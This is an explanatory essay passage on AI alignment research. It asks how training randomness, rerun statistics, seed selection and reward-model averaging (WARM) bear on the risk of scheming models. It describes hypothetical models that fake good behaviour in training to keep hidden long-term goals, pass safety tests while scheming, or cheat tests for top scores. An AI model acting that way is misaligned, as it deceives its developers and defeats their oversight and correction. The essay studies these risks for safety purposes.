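Randomness only picks one goal from the distribution that the training method and data create. The number of possible goals of a given kind doesn't determine how likely that kind is. Suppose 90% of runs produce the intended goal and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,000 scheming goals. Scheming goals outnumber the intended one 1,000 to 1, but the risk of getting one is only 10%. A process can also become less random and more dangerous at the same time, as in the earlier example of the cheese and the dish.

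*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes one way that scheming could arise through chance and another that doesn't involve chance. In the first, path dependence is high, and a model picks up rough substitute goals early in training, such as collecting gold coins. Once the model understands the training process, a small change can turn one of these into a long-term goal. The model then performs well in training to get coins later. It would perform equally well if it wanted stamps, so training puts no further pressure on the goal, and the random early preference becomes permanent.

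Hubinger argues that if path dependence is low, training could favor scheming because a goal like "gold coins, over the long term" takes fewer bits to specify than a complicated intended goal. Every rerun would then produce a schemer, and almost none of its goal content would come from noise. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards expecting low path dependence.

The early preference may also be less stable than the high path dependence story implies. Carlsmith mentions an objection from Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, that a goal with no effect on behaviour in training might "float around". The model would then move between scheming goals while its reward stayed the same, much like genetic drift. This would make the final goal more random without making the model any safer.

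### The case that it matters little

An AI doesn't need random goal content to be dangerous. A paperclip maximiser has a very short goal, and every run of a badly designed process might produce one. Yudkowsky thinks any simple goal someone proposes programming into an AI is almost certainly wrong. Removing the random detail from a bad goal would therefore usually leave a shorter goal that is still bad.

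Most random quirks may also concern things nobody minds. The mouse's preference for the left-hand door doesn't matter if both doors lead to cheese. Belrose and Pope make a similar point about frogs. Evolution didn't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because the two usually coincide in a frog's surroundings. On their view, an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

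A model with quirks in its goals can be relied on to behave well only if the situations it is likely to meet resemble those in training. A frog that snaps at moving black dots as if they were insects would starve in a laboratory full of them. A single serious quirk can also be enough to cause trouble. If a model has 100 independent quirks and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%. The 1% is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

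### Reruns, copies and chosen seeds

Regardless of how much of a goal comes from chance, a safety test on one trained model is weaker evidence about a second model trained by the same recipe. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) makes this point about reward models.

Suppose 1 run in 500 produces a model with a bad trait. The chance that ten reruns include at least one such model is

1 − (499/500)^10 ≈ 2%

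If a trait appears in about 1 in 500 training runs, a developer would need to rerun training 347 times for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 1,500 times for a 95% chance. If the trait appears in none of ten reruns, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is still 26%. These figures assume that the test always recognises the trait, but a scheming model might pass the test every time.

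Randomness can also make an ineffective repair look successful. If a trait appears in 30% of runs, a developer who finds it, changes the data and retrains will see it disappear 70% of the time even if the change did nothing. Retraining several times on the old data and several times on the new data would help separate the effect of the repair from luck.

Copying also makes a rare trait riskier, because either all the copies have it or none do. If a million animals each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of developing a trait, about 2,000 would have it, give or take a hundred. If a company trains one model with the same chance and runs a million copies, there is a 1 in 500 chance that all million have the trait. The average is still 2,000, but in the bad case there are no normal copies to notice the problem or limit the damage. Copies would also share their goals, and Carlsmith lists similar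 motivations among AIs as one reason that scheming might be worthwhile for them.

Developers who train with many seeds and keep the best-scoring model are selecting for the score rather than leaving the result to chance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats selecting outputs by their score as a form of optimisation that, like training, can exploit the score's faults. The same should apply to selecting seeds. Hubinger mentions a related problem in which researchers can repeat a training run until one result looks statistically significant.

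*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a limit on how misleading the winning score can be. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the best of K candidates has an average overstatement of at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the errors. This is about 2.1 standard deviations for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand. The proof concerns responses from a model, but it would cover seeds too if their scoring errors meet the same condition.

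Choosing the best seed is still useful if the score mostly measures what the developer wants, but it also favors any bad trait that raises the score. If 1 run in 500 produces a model that cheats on the test and always gets the top score, the best of 50 runs will be a cheating model 9.5% of the time. Selection makes the trait almost 50 times as common as it would be in a single run.

### Comparing and averaging runs

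Comparing reruns can show a developer which parts of a goal depend on the seed. It can't show which of the remaining parts are wrong. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

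If the models' shared error c has variance 1 and each model's independent error u has variance 4, the average of five models has an error variance of 1.8, and the average of twenty has 1.2. Adding more models can't bring it below 1. The disagreement between the models doesn't depend on c, and all the scores would stay the same if we added any amount to the true quality of an answer and subtracted it from every model's error. Detecting a shared error therefore takes evidence from outside the group, such as human judgements or an exact check of the answer.

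Running many reward models is expensive, so Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average their weights to make a single model. The method has three steps:

1. Start from one pre-trained language model.
2. Fine-tune several reward models from it on the same human preferences, with different data orders and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The copies can also start from different points in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.
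3. Average each weight across the finished models.

It is surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. Their hidden units can be in different orders, so the average mixes units with different functions. Shared pre-training keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close enough to avoid this. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two such models produced a model at least as accurate as the two were on average.

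Weight averaging also reduces the influence of mistakes in the human judgements. Each run memorises mislabelled examples in its own way, while the features that help predict human preferences recur across runs. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights keeps what the runs have in common, whereas averaging the scores preserves much of the memorisation. In a summarisation task, a language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a separate model of human preferences.

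Averaging more models let training continue for longer before the summaries got worse, but they still got worse eventually. Part of the reason may be that human judges favour easily spotted signs of quality, such as length or politeness. All the runs learn from these judgements, so they share the resulting errors, which belong to c.

The method also can't average out chance in pre-training, because every reward model inherits the same pre-trained weights and so shares any random effects in them. This is a serious gap, given how much the pre-training seed affected the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues. They note that work on weight averaging has covered only models with shared pre-training. Later methods also combine parts of reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges a mixture of specialised sub-networks, reviews several of these methods and warns that a single reward model can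 still inherit systematic biases.

### More specific training

A developer can also remove a tie by adding training examples in which the tied goals lead to different rewards. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did this. Adding such examples can correct an error that every run shares, which averaging cannot do. But someone has to think of the distinction first, and Yudkowsky's worry about the 50 ambiguous bytes is that the data may never cover some of the distinctions that matter.

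Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest correcting the goal repeatedly instead of trying to complete it in advance. In their model, people watch what the robot does and keep updating its proxy goal to include the attributes they care about most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. It works whether chance or the designers left attributes out of the original goal, but the robot must not interfere with the updates.

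Neither approach clearly works on a schemer. Hubinger points out that even if training were so thorough that a model had to fully understand what its developers want, a schemer would still behave perfectly throughout. More examples can't make training favor an aligned model over a schemer, because both give the rewarded answers. Carlsmith therefore suggests doing the most intensive adversarial training (searching for situations where the model behaves badly) before the model understands that it is in training. At that stage, a model with the wrong goal would still act on it and lose reward.
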